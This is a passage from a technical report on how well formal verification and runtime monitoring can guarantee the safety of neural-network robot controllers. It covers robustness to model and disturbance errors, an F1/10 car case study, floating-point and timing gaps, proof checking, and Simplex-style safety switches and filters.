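The acceptable bound on the failure rate depends on how often the robot works and what happens when it fails. A robot that performs 50 tasks a day with a failure rate of 0.1% fails about every 20 days. That may be acceptable if it drops a towel, but if it could injure someone, the required rate might be below one in a million. Showing that takes about 3 million runs without a failure. At 90 seconds per run, one robot would need eight and a half years of continuous operation. A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish in just over three days, but the runs would have to start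 again after each retraining.

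## Do the certified conditions match the conditions a real robot meets?

A closed-loop proof applies to a real robot only while the proof's assumptions are correct about the starting state, the plant, the disturbances, the sensors, the length of the run and anyone else nearby. *Physical AI* notes that no controller is robust to uncertainty that nobody has specified.

### How the assumptions fail

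An interruption can leave a robot outside the certified set of starting states. Someone may bump it, lift it onto a table or restart it halfway through a turn, and it has to continue from wherever it is. CORA's proof for the quadrotor covered a range of starting positions and speeds but no initial tilt, so it doesn't cover a take-off from a sloping lawn.

The equations that model a robot's motion become less accurate as the robot changes. Tyres wear, batteries weaken, and picking up a heavy box changes the robot's mass and balance. Engineers also deliberately leave out some effects, such as a car's sideways slip in a fast turn, to keep a proof manageable.

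Someone must choose the disturbance bound, and the weather may exceed it. A proof that assumes gusts of up to 8 metres per second does not apply in a gust of 9. If the bound is high enough to cover every storm, usually no controller can satisfy the condition. Sensor models, including the perception models for cameras and LiDAR, have the same problem.

Certified time horizons are short, and short proofs can be joined into a longer one only if each run ends in a state from which the next proof may start. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes a simulated racing car on a track made of segments, each with a limit of 30 steps. The controller finishes each segment with a heading of exactly zero, the heading it needs to start the next. It can therefore drive any sequence of segments safely, provided that it always knows its true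 state. If it leaves a segment at a slight angle, the proof for the next segment no longer applies.

The behaviour of other agents is the hardest condition to put into a formula. The aircraft proof assumed an intruder that flies straight, and the cruise control benchmark assumes a lead car that brakes at a commanded 2 metres per second squared, although drivers in an emergency brake much harder. Treating a pedestrian as a bounded disturbance doesn't work well, because the bound would have to include a pedestrian who runs at the robot from any side, and few robots could avoid that. Manganaris and colleagues report that formal methods for several interacting robots are far less developed than those for one. Researchers have tried contracts, in which each robot guarantees what the others assume about it, but not at the scale of a practical deployment, and contracts don't cover pedestrians, who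 guarantee nothing about their behaviour.

### How much error the balancing robot tolerates

The balancing robot is simple enough to work out exactly how far its certificate stretches. Its plant is x⁺ = 1.1x + u, its motor corrects the lean by at most 0.5 degrees per step, and the certificate covers leans from −2 to 2 degrees. Suppose that the plant's coefficient is really a, and that a wind pushes the robot by up to w degrees per step. At a lean of x, for x of at least 1 degree, the plant adds (a − 1)x, the wind adds up to w, and the motor takes away 0.5. The robot stays within x on either side if

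(a − 1)x + w ≤ 0.5.

For x = 2 and no wind, this holds for coefficients up to 1.25. With the original coefficient of 1.1, it holds for winds up to 0.3. The robot with the heavier top, whose coefficient was 1.3, fell because at 2 degrees it gains 0.6 degrees per step and loses only 0.5.

The two tolerances share the same 0.5-degree margin. A robot with a coefficient of 1.2 in a wind of 0.2 is within each limit separately, but from a lean of 2 degrees the combined effect is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 = 0.6 degrees, which exceeds the margin, so the robot falls over.

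This covers only half of the specification, the requirement that the lean never exceeds 2 degrees. The robot also had to be within 0.5 degrees of upright from the fifth step on, and that requirement is much easier to violate. It holds for winds up to about 0.035 degrees per step, or a coefficient up to about 1.125. With a coefficient 2.5% higher than the model's, the robot no longer meets it.

### The F1/10 car in a real corridor

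Few studies have given verified and unverified controllers the same physical test. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) did so in *Case Study* with the F1/10, the small racing car whose LiDAR missed walls in a real corridor.

The car drives at constant throttle along corridors with right-angle turns, at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Every 0.1 seconds, a network reads LiDAR distances and sets the steering angle, up to 15 degrees either way. The plant model ignores sideways slip. Models of this type work reasonably well below 5 metres per second, but the car can reach about 18 metres per second.

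Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. They then used Verisig, a reachability tool, to try to prove that if the car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor and drives for 7 seconds, it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. The car rounds one corner in that time.

A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks read only 21, 41 or 61 of them. With 21 rays, Verisig verified 7 of 12 controllers. With 41, it nearly verified one of two, but 2 of the 100 pieces of the starting range were still unfinished after 24 hours. With 61, it verified neither of two. The networks took up only about 10% of the computing time. The plant model took up most of it, especially the LiDAR part, because near a corner one ray may hit either of two walls and the tool has to follow each case separately.

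All twelve 21-ray controllers then drove the car in a real corridor of the same dimensions. Each made ten 7-second runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is easier than staying 0.3 metres away.

| Safe runs | 7 verified controllers | 5 unverified controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Surfaces covered | 64 of 70 (91%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
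| Surfaces uncovered | 47 of 70 (67%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Uncovered, DDPG controllers only | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Uncovered, TD3 controllers only | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |

These totals are this report's own sums of the results that Ivanov and colleagues list for each controller. The samples are small, and ten runs of one controller are weak evidence about other controllers. An unverified controller may still be safe, because four of the five proof attempts ran out of time and the tool crashed during the fifth.

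When the corridor's reflective surfaces were covered, both the verified and unverified controllers drove well, so verification didn't help in choosing between them. Ivanov and colleagues nevertheless describe the verification result as strongly correlated with safe performance in this setting. LiDAR faults caused the remaining crashes, and they still occurred because covering the surfaces didn't remove every reflection.

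With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers did somewhat better overall because more of them were trained with TD3 (five of the seven, compared with one of the five unverified controllers). Every TD3 controller, verified or not, was safe in nine runs out of ten. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones did worse than the unverified ones. One verified DDPG controller crashed in all ten runs, so by the zero-failure formula its failure rate in that corridor is above 74% with 95% confidence.

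The difficulty of verifying a controller was a better guide to its safety in uncovered runs than whether verification succeeded. Verisig verified five TD3 controllers by splitting the starting range into 0.5-centimetre pieces, and these were safe in 45 of 50 uncovered runs. The two verified DDPG controllers needed 0.2-centimetre pieces and were safe in 2 of 20. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network needing smaller pieces may be more sensitive to changes in its input. The results fit that explanation, but with so few controllers, the training algorithm could explain the difference equally well.

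The crashes don't contradict the proofs, which assumed that every ray measures the distance to a wall. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by deleting five rays around the turn. With those rays missing, the verified controller that had crashed ten times was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and two of the TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. But neither algorithm could train a controller that tolerated the missing rays. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) has since used missing rays to test monitoring software.

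Waite and colleagues later included lost beams in a proof for one of the TD3 controllers, using the same 20-centimetre range. The original proof for this controller was split into 40 pieces and took a total of about 90 hours of computation. The new one required 8,236 pieces at about three hours each, or about 24,600 hours. Their noise model also overestimates the safety of the worst controller they tried, which had no safe runs in the real corridor but was safe in 29% of simulated runs. They left testing the newly verified system on the real car to future work.

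### Proofs over sets of disturbances and plants

The most direct remedy is to prove the property for a whole set of disturbances. The Lyapunov condition from earlier then needs one more term. Li and colleagues require, for every state x in the region and every permitted disturbance w,

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) limits how much the disturbance can raise V in one step. If ψ(w) never exceeds κρ, a robot with V(x) ≤ ρ has V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)ρ + κρ = ρ, so it stays in the level set whatever the disturbances do.

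For the balancing robot, V = |x|, ρ = 2 and ψ(w) = |w|. Without wind, each step from a lean of up to 2 degrees reduces the lean by at least 15%, so κ = 0.15, and the wind may reach 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 degrees per step. This is the same limit as before, but a verifier can also find such limits for robots where nobody could work them out by hand.

An uncertain plant parameter can be modeled as another disturbance. The proof then also covers a parameter that changes at every step, which is more than a robot with an unknown but fixed load needs.

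Robust proofs are harder to obtain and guarantee less. The verifier has to search a box with one dimension for each state variable and each disturbance, so a 12-variable quadrotor with three wind components and an unknown mass has 16 dimensions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* points out that training is also harder, because one function V has to decrease under every permitted disturbance. The guarantee is weaker because a robot in a constant wind stays in the region but may never settle at the target.

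The certified region usually shrinks as well. For the balancing robot, covering every coefficient up to 1.3 reduces the range from 2 degrees to 1.67. Better training can recover some of the lost region. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) studies a pendulum whose motor may deliver anything from 75% to 125% of the commanded torque. A conventional method based on matrix inequalities certified an area of 0.80, in units of angle times angular speed. Training V for a fixed controller raised the certified area to 7.1, and training V and the controller together raised it to 8.1.

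### Measuring how wrong the model is

A robust proof only moves the question to whether the bound on the disturbance is right, and for model error nobody needs to guess. Engineers can run the model beside the system it describes and measure the difference. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that includes random effects:

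1. They choose sample states so densely that every state lies within a distance ε of one of them.
2. From each sample they try every permitted command many times in the simulator and average the resulting states.
3. They fit a function of the state and command that is at least as large as the gap between this average and the model's prediction.
4. They add one allowance for states between the samples, which grows with ε, and another for the error in the averages.

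The controller then has to meet its specification for every model error within this function.

A proof may succeed only if its bound on the model's error depends on the state. Suppose the balancing robot's true coefficient is 1.12. The model's error is then 0.02x, or at most 0.04 degrees for leans of up to 2 degrees. The settling requirement allows an error of only about 0.035 degrees, so a proof that assumes the error could be 0.04 degrees at any lean fails. The proof succeeds with the bound 0.02|x|, because the error shrinks to zero as the robot comes upright.

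Random effects matter too. Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, that had been designed using an earlier error bound that ignored randomness. In 1,000 runs from the same start in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, the robot hit an obstacle 44 times.

The method needs a lot of data. Sampling the balancing robot's lean every 0.1 degrees from −2 to 2 gives 41 states, and testing ten commands 100 times each in every state takes 41,000 one-step experiments. With 41 values for each of a cart-pole's four variables, the total is 2.8 billion. Halving the allowance for averaging error takes four times as many repeats. The guarantee limits only the average next state, so a single step can be further off, and its stated confidence applies to each state and command separately.

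More importantly, Sangeerth and colleagues measure the gap between a model and a simulator, and assume that the simulator closely approximates reality. Using the physical robot instead of the simulator would remove this assumption, but few robots could survive billions of experiments, many of which start with the robot about to fall.

### Certificates learned from recorded runs

Another approach learns the certificate from recordings of the real robot, without a model. *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) trains a network to produce a Lyapunov function from the error between the path a robot should follow and the path it took. The function is V = ξᵀQξ, where ξ contains the tracking error and its rate of change. The network's output determines the matrix Q in a way that guarantees V is positive whenever ξ isn't zero. Training then penalises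 any recorded moment at which V fails to fall. The method requires no access to the control software, so it would suit a commercial robot whose maker keeps its code secret.

There is little evidence for Shen's method, which tolerates some violations to allow for noise. The paper reports no experimental results, and its formal condition only requires that V grow no faster than a positive constant ε. A tracking error that grows slowly forever can satisfy this, so the condition doesn't establish stability in the usual sense.

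Even under better conditions, the recordings would not cover every state. For example, a balancing robot with the dangerous coefficient of 1.3 might be recorded only at leans below 1 degree. At those leans, each step multiplies the lean by 0.8, so V = x² falls at every recorded moment, but the same robot topples from 2 degrees. To extend a certificate beyond the recorded states, engineers need a limit on how quickly the robot's behaviour can change from one state to the next, and that limit is also an assumption about the plant.

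### Recent tests on hardware

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) compared a mathematically certified controller with statistically verified ones on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. The certified controller was linear, and its certificate held for a linear approximation of each robot. They started with the linear controller's certified region, trained a neural controller, tested it from random starting states in simulation, enlarged the region and repeated these steps. They accepted a region when the test showed with 99% confidence that at most 1% of starts would fail.

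The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the certified region for the cart-pole and 224 times the volume for the quadrotor. Since the cart-pole has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12, both final regions are on average about 1.57 times as wide as the certified ones in each direction.

All three controllers flew the quadrotor through a series of waypoints in still air, in a 4 × 4 × 2.5 metre flight cage. When a powerful fan blew across the course, the certified linear controller failed, but both neural controllers finished. Curcio and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatch between the linear model and the real quadrotor, which the fan made worse; the certificate covered neither the mismatch nor the fan. On the cart-pole, the neural controller trained with noise settled in under 2 seconds in every test, while the linear one usually took more than 18 seconds.

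Controllers from the first stage of training had passed the same statistical test on the original, smaller region. Neither of the quadrotor controllers from that stage completed the course in a more detailed simulator supplied by the manufacturer, so passing the test in one simulator didn't ensure success even in another. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a larger verified region is essential for transfer to hardware, but the final controllers had also trained for longer, which could explain part of their success. Training the quadrotor controllers took 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, or 32 hours with noise. The reported factors compare one simulated region with another, so they don't measure the share of real flight conditions that either region covers.

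*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gives a coverage figure. The controller has two parts. A large model interprets the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons, which also reads the LiDAR and chooses the action. Only the small network has to pass verification, which checks that it follows rules such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead, whatever numbers the large model might send.

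For a physical Stretch, a wheeled indoor robot, the verifier certified 77.1% of the small network's possible inputs. For the rest, a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield.

The certified share of 77.1% counts every combination of inputs equally, however often the robot meets it. The shield was active in only 7.8% of steps, although 22.9% of the inputs were uncertified, and a more cluttered room could change the 7.8% even with the same network. The verification is statistical, with a target of at most 0.5% unsafe inputs in the certified part at 97.6% confidence. It covers the choice of action but not the robot's motion afterwards, and it relies on properly calibrated sensors. Corsi and colleagues tested the choice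 of action, the motion and the sensors together only in the 18 shielded runs. By the zero-failure formula, those runs put the collision rate below about 15% in rooms like the one they used.

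## Is the software that runs on the robot the software that was verified?

A proof can model the plant, the wind and the sensors correctly but not the software that runs on the robot. Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over exact real numbers, but the robot's processor stores each number in 32 bits or fewer, rounds after almost every operation, and takes time to compute each command.

### Arithmetic with a limited number of digits

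Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can store 2²⁴ exactly, but the next number it can store is 2²⁴ + 2. A processor that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore rounds the first sum back to 2²⁴ and gets 0. In double precision, which keeps 53 digits, the answer is 1. The order matters too, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision.

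A neuron adds up dozens or hundreds of products, and a graphics card splits that sum among many parallel units. The order of the additions depends on the hardware and software library. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five standard implementations of the same image networks on ordinary processors and graphics cards. The first layer's outputs usually differed by less than a millionth, but one fast graphics-card method was off by several ten-thousandths. For every implementation, they found images that violated a claim the verifier had reported as proved.

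Rounding errors in the balancing robot's controller have the same effect as a very light wind. In single precision, an addition is off by at most about a ten-millionth of a degree, while the certificate tolerates winds of about 0.035 degrees per step. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common on AI chips, keeps only eight binary digits. In that format, rounding the sum x + 1 can alone cause an error of 0.008, which shifts the command by 0.004, a tenth of the tolerance.

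Some controllers have no margin for rounding errors. The ACAS Xu networks select the advice with the best score, so when two scores almost tie, rounding can change which way the aircraft turns.

Rounding can also invalidate an assumption in a proof. The hand-made certificate for the balancing robot assumed that a larger lean always leads to a larger next lean. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where a similar property fails. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, always rises with x. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 to 0.93749994 as x goes from 15 to 15.000003.

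### Sound on paper, unsound on the robot

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own arithmetic by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Its bounds then always contain the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic. However, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that these bounds may not contain the output of the deployed network. In the sum above, a verifier that computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gets 1 for both bounds, while a robot that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gets 0.

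Researchers tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations, on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. Each verifier missed the harmful behaviour in at least one network. One of these networks recognised 98% of handwritten digits in one environment and 0.1% in another.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network. The result matters most to a robot maker who buys a trained network and relies on a verifier to check it, a situation that Jia and Rinard also describe.

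The bounds hold for the deployed network if the processor always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. A small controller running on a single processor core can meet this condition, though changing the chip or maths library may require repeating the proof. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and his colleagues show that sorting the numbers by size doesn't reliably find it, and they suspect the general problem is NP-hard.

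### Including the rounding in the proof

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds an allowance for rounding to an existing method for image classifiers. Let m be the winning class's lead over a rival for a given image, and let L limit how fast that lead can change as the image changes. In exact arithmetic, the rival can't win after any change of size ε or less if m > Lε. Murray's condition is

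m > Lε + E,

where E bounds the rounding error in the lead, both for the original image and for the changed one. The calculation of E goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error from the layer before and adds some of its own.

The check takes about a millisecond per image. These are the shares of 10,000 test images that it certified:

| Images | Exact arithmetic | Single precision |
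|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% |

Each photograph has 3,072 inputs, so the sums are longer and the error bound is larger. In 16-bit arithmetic, the bounds became so loose that the method certified no images.

A controller with 12 inputs and layers of 64 neurons has much shorter sums, so single-precision rounding should affect it little. A closed-loop proof could then treat the rounding bound as another disturbance. But Murray's theory covers ReLU networks, and the quadrotor controller in the ARCH competition uses sigmoid, whose computation adds its own rounding errors. The theory also assumes standard floating-point behaviour, so it doesn't cover every deployment that Szász and his colleagues consider.

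Another approach is to verify the network's program code, which specifies the numerical precision and the order of operations. Manino and colleagues translated networks and parts of networks into C, a programming language common in embedded devices. They then ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks, with 15 minutes of processor time for each task. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and left the rest undecided.

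The tasks closest to robotics were 296 properties of control networks for a cart-pole, aircraft flying in formation and a spacecraft docking. These networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. One tool, CBMC, solved 80 of the 296, and the other seven solved none. CBMC also raised 121 false alarms elsewhere in the benchmark. Each property concerns a single pass through the network, so even solving all 296 would not verify the closed loop.

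### Fixed-point networks

Engineers can also switch to fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole number of small, equal steps, such as 1/256 of a degree. Adding these numbers is exact in any order as long as the total fits in the available bits. Rounding happens only when a multiplication gives a fraction of a step, and then the error is at most half a step. *No Soundness in the Real World* mentions this bounded error as a possible route to proofs that hold for the deployed network.

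When the balancing robot's controller works in multiples of 1/256, rounding the sensor reading changes the command by at most 0.001 degrees. The additions and ReLUs are exact, and the final multiplication by 0.5 adds an error of at most 0.002 degrees. A proof that allows for a wind of 0.003 degrees per step therefore covers all the rounding, whatever chip the robot uses.

Networks that use small whole numbers in this way are called quantised networks, and many robots use them to save memory and power. The proof also has to rule out overflow, which is easy for a small network. If weights and inputs are 8-bit numbers, each product is at most 16,384 in size, so a sum of 64 products stays below 1.1 million, well under the limit of about 2.1 billion for a 32-bit total.

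Quantising a network after verifying it rounds the weights and produces a different network, so the original verification result may not hold. Engineers have to verify the quantised version or prove a bound on the difference between the two.

### Timing

Closed-loop proofs also make assumptions about when the controller acts. In one ARCH benchmark, a network applies torque to an inverted pendulum. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, moving away at up to 0.2 radians per second. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian.

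In the benchmark, the controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it until the next one. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each proved the requirement under this rule in less than 5 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the command as changing continuously with the state. It found a violation in which the pendulum starts at the largest angle and speed and is still beyond 1 radian after half a second.

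Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops, even though the network and the pendulum are the same. The controller fails when it reacts continuously but not when it reacts 20 times a second, so faster reactions do not always make a controller safer. A verified controller therefore needs a new proof if it is sped up.

Neither model includes the time between reading a sensor and applying the command. Suppose the balancing robot is held at 2 degrees and then released. If each command uses a reading from one step earlier, the robot still meets its specification. If the reading is two steps old, the robot keeps correcting after it passes upright, and by the seventh step it leans 0.65 degrees the other way, exceeding the 0.5-degree limit.

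A proof can cover a fixed delay if the state includes the old readings. That gives the balancing robot three state variables instead of one, and a larger robot would need many more. Engineers then have to make sure the computer never exceeds the assumed delay, even when it is processing camera images or writing a log.

### Checking the verifier's answer

A verifier is also software and can have bugs, like the code that skipped part of the box in the earlier aircraft certificate. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes mature network verifiers as so complex that proving them correct would be close to infeasible. It is more practical for the verifier to output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

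A "violated" verdict is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample. For a "holds" verdict, the verifier has to supply evidence that no counterexample exists. One example is the claim that the balancing robot's command, u, never exceeds 0.6. For leans from −2 to 0, u + 0.5r = 0.5, where r is the first neuron's output. A violation would need u > 0.6, and r ≥ 0 because a ReLU's output is never negative. Adding 0.5 times the second inequality to the first gives u + 0.5r > 0.6, which contradicts the equation.

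The multipliers 1 and 0.5 are the evidence for this half of the range. A verifier may need a long search to find them, but a checker only has to multiply and add. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking takes time proportional to the size of the problem, even with exact fractions. With exact fractions, rounding errors in the verifier can't affect the result.

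A complete proof needs evidence for every case the verifier split the problem into, so storing it can take a lot of memory even for a small network (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that made proofs about ten times smaller on several benchmarks by removing steps the conclusion doesn't need.

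Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) count only a handful of verifiers that produce proofs, most of them in their own formats. Their paper, *PICID*, presents one that uses a standard format, so that an independent checker can read its proofs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the checker built into Marabou, an established network verifier, itself uses floating-point arithmetic. Checkable proofs also do not close the gap between ideal and deployed networks. Murray found inputs that a formally verified certifier, working in exact fractions, declared robust although the running network was not robust on them.

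Proof checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, let it accept a proof of a false statement, according to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026). Lean's developers released a fix the day they received the report. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's core in several languages, so people can check a proof with more than one version, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

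Formally verifying a checker rules out only the errors that its specification covers. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built formally verified checkers for the output of other solvers. One deliberately broken version, made as a test, printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. It still passed formal verification because the specification did not yet cover the step that prints the verdict.

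### AI-written proofs about the rest of the software

The network is a small part of a robot's program. Other code reads the sensors, converts units, passes messages and drives the motors, and until recently, proving properties of such code took experts years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make these proofs far cheaper, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again.

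Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). They show that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude derived the specifications from existing tests, and a separate proof checker, Rocq, checked the proofs. The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a popular XML parser.

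These libraries are general-purpose software, but the same approach could plausibly cover much of a robot's conventional code. Good candidates are the programs that decode sensor messages and read configuration files, the code that converts between metres and network inputs, and the monitor that overrides the network in an emergency. The approach could also cover the code that multiplies the weights and adds the results. Murray similarly used Claude to write about 9,000 lines of machine-checked proofs about rounding, and audited the definitions and main theorems by hand.

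The published proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled Linux, as РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains. A robot usually runs many tasks at once and must meet deadlines, so its software would need further proofs about timing and how the tasks interact.

A program can also run without crashing and still steer the robot wrongly. If the code for the cart on a spring left out the step that subtracts 10 from the network's output, the omission would cause no memory error, so a proof that the code never crashes would still succeed. To catch the mistake, someone has to specify how the code should convert the network's output, and an AI can then try to prove that the code does this.

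## What happens when a robot leaves its certified region?

A robot with correct software can still leave its certified region when someone shoves it, overloads it or sends it out in a storm. Many learned controllers have no certificate at all. In both cases, engineers can protect the robot with runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the robot while it operates and overrides the learned controller before it does harm.

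*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a system of this kind saved a human pilot in May 2016. A student in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its collision-avoidance system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed no model of the pilot, so the same approach works when a neural network flies the aircraft.

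### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, the Simplex architecture, combines an unverified controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a switch that selects between them. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

The switch has to act while the backup can still recover. Take again the robot that drives towards a wall at 3 metres per second and needs 2.25 metres to stop. The switch checks it every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller keeps asking for constant speed:

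| Distance now | Distance at next check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 2.4 m | allow, since 2.4 is more than 2.25 |
| 2.4 m | 2.1 m | brake now |

The robot stops 0.15 metres from the wall. If the switch had happened one check later, the robot would have hit the wall at about 0.8 metres per second.

A switch that hands control to a backup controller only after the robot has broken a safety rule can act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup controller can prevent the crash.

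For this robot, engineers can work out the recoverable states in advance. For more complicated robots, the switch can simulate the backup during operation. It predicts where the proposed command would take the robot, simulates the backup from there, and allows the command only if the simulated run stays safe and ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill. This also handles moving obstacles, but the prediction gets less accurate as the recovery manoeuvre gets longer. The 2022 analysis uses reachable sets instead of single simulated runs, and its switch activates the backup if the car's set touches an obstacle or another vehicle's set.

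In the traditional design, the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) added a rule for returning control to the network, and retrained the network on the situations in which it had proposed unsafe actions. The rule needs some margin, because without it a robot at the edge of the recoverable states could switch between its two controllers several times a second.

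### What still needs a proof

VerSAILLE, the method that reuses proofs about permitted manoeuvres, requires a proof that the network's command is acceptable in every state. A Simplex switch checks only the network's latest command, so it requires no proof about the network. Engineers must instead prove that the backup keeps the robot safe whenever it takes over in a recoverable state, and that the switch acts in time. These proofs still depend on the plant model, the limits on disturbances and the accuracy of the sensors.

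This tradeoff is worthwhile for large networks because the proof is no harder for a policy with 7 billion parameters than for one with two neurons, and it stays valid when engineers retrain the policy.

Engineers can do without proving in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. At every step, the backup proposes a complete escape plan. If a monitor can confirm that the plan is safe, the robot stores it. Otherwise, the robot falls back on the last plan that passed. A faulty backup can therefore make the robot overcautious but not unsafe. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

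Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance doesn't replace confidence in the main controller. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous command in 1,000. That may be good enough if the controller gives one such command a year, but if it gives 1,000 a day, the monitor would miss one a day on average.

### The smallest safe correction

A Simplex switch either accepts a command or replaces it entirely. A safety filter changes the command only as much as necessary. It uses a barrier function h, which is positive in safe states, and the condition that h must not fall too fast. For a plant ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter takes the network's proposal u₀ and solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

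minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h·f + ∇h·g u ≥ −αh and u ∈ U,

where U is the set of commands that the motors can carry out.

In a given state, everything in the condition except u is a known number. Write a for ∇h·g and b for ∇h·f + αh, and the condition becomes a·u + b ≥ 0. The permitted commands lie on one side of a straight line (or, with more motors, a flat surface). If the proposal is on the permitted side, the filter leaves it alone. If not, the nearest permitted command is straight across the line:

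u = u₀ − [(a·u₀ + b)/‖a‖²] a.

If the motors can't deliver this command, the filter has to search for the nearest one that they can.

The robot from the earlier example can drive in any direction across a floor with a round pillar of radius 1 metre centred at (3, 0). The barrier function is the squared distance from the robot to the pillar's centre, minus 1, and α is 1 per second. The robot is at (1.5, 0.5), and the network outputs u₀ = (1, 0), a velocity of 1 metre per second towards the pillar.

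- The barrier value is h = 1.5² + 0.5² − 1 = 1.5.
- Its gradient is (−3, 1), so under the proposal h would fall at a rate of 3 per second.
- The condition allows a rate of at most 1.5, so the proposal breaks it by 1.5.
- The correction is (1.5/10) × (−3, 1) = (−0.45, 0.15).

The robot therefore drives at (0.55, 0.15), slowing down and starting to steer round the pillar. A Simplex backup that only brakes would have stopped the robot.

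### Shields during training

A robot that learns by trial and error needs the most protection early in training, when it has learned the least. Engineers can run the same kind of monitor during training, and Hobbs and colleagues note that researchers usually call it a shield in that setting. If the robot chooses from a short list of actions, the shield removes any that could lead to a state with no safe way out, and the learning algorithm chooses from the rest.

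For example, a robot moves along a corridor divided into squares, with a staircase at the end. At each step it can speed up by one square per step, hold its speed, or slow down by one. It is moving at 2 squares per step, and there are 4 free squares ahead. If it speeds up, it moves 3 squares and has 1 left, but it needs 2 + 1 = 3 more squares to stop, so the shield blocks this action. If it holds its speed, it moves 2 squares and has 2 left. It needs only 1 to stop, so the shield allows this action.

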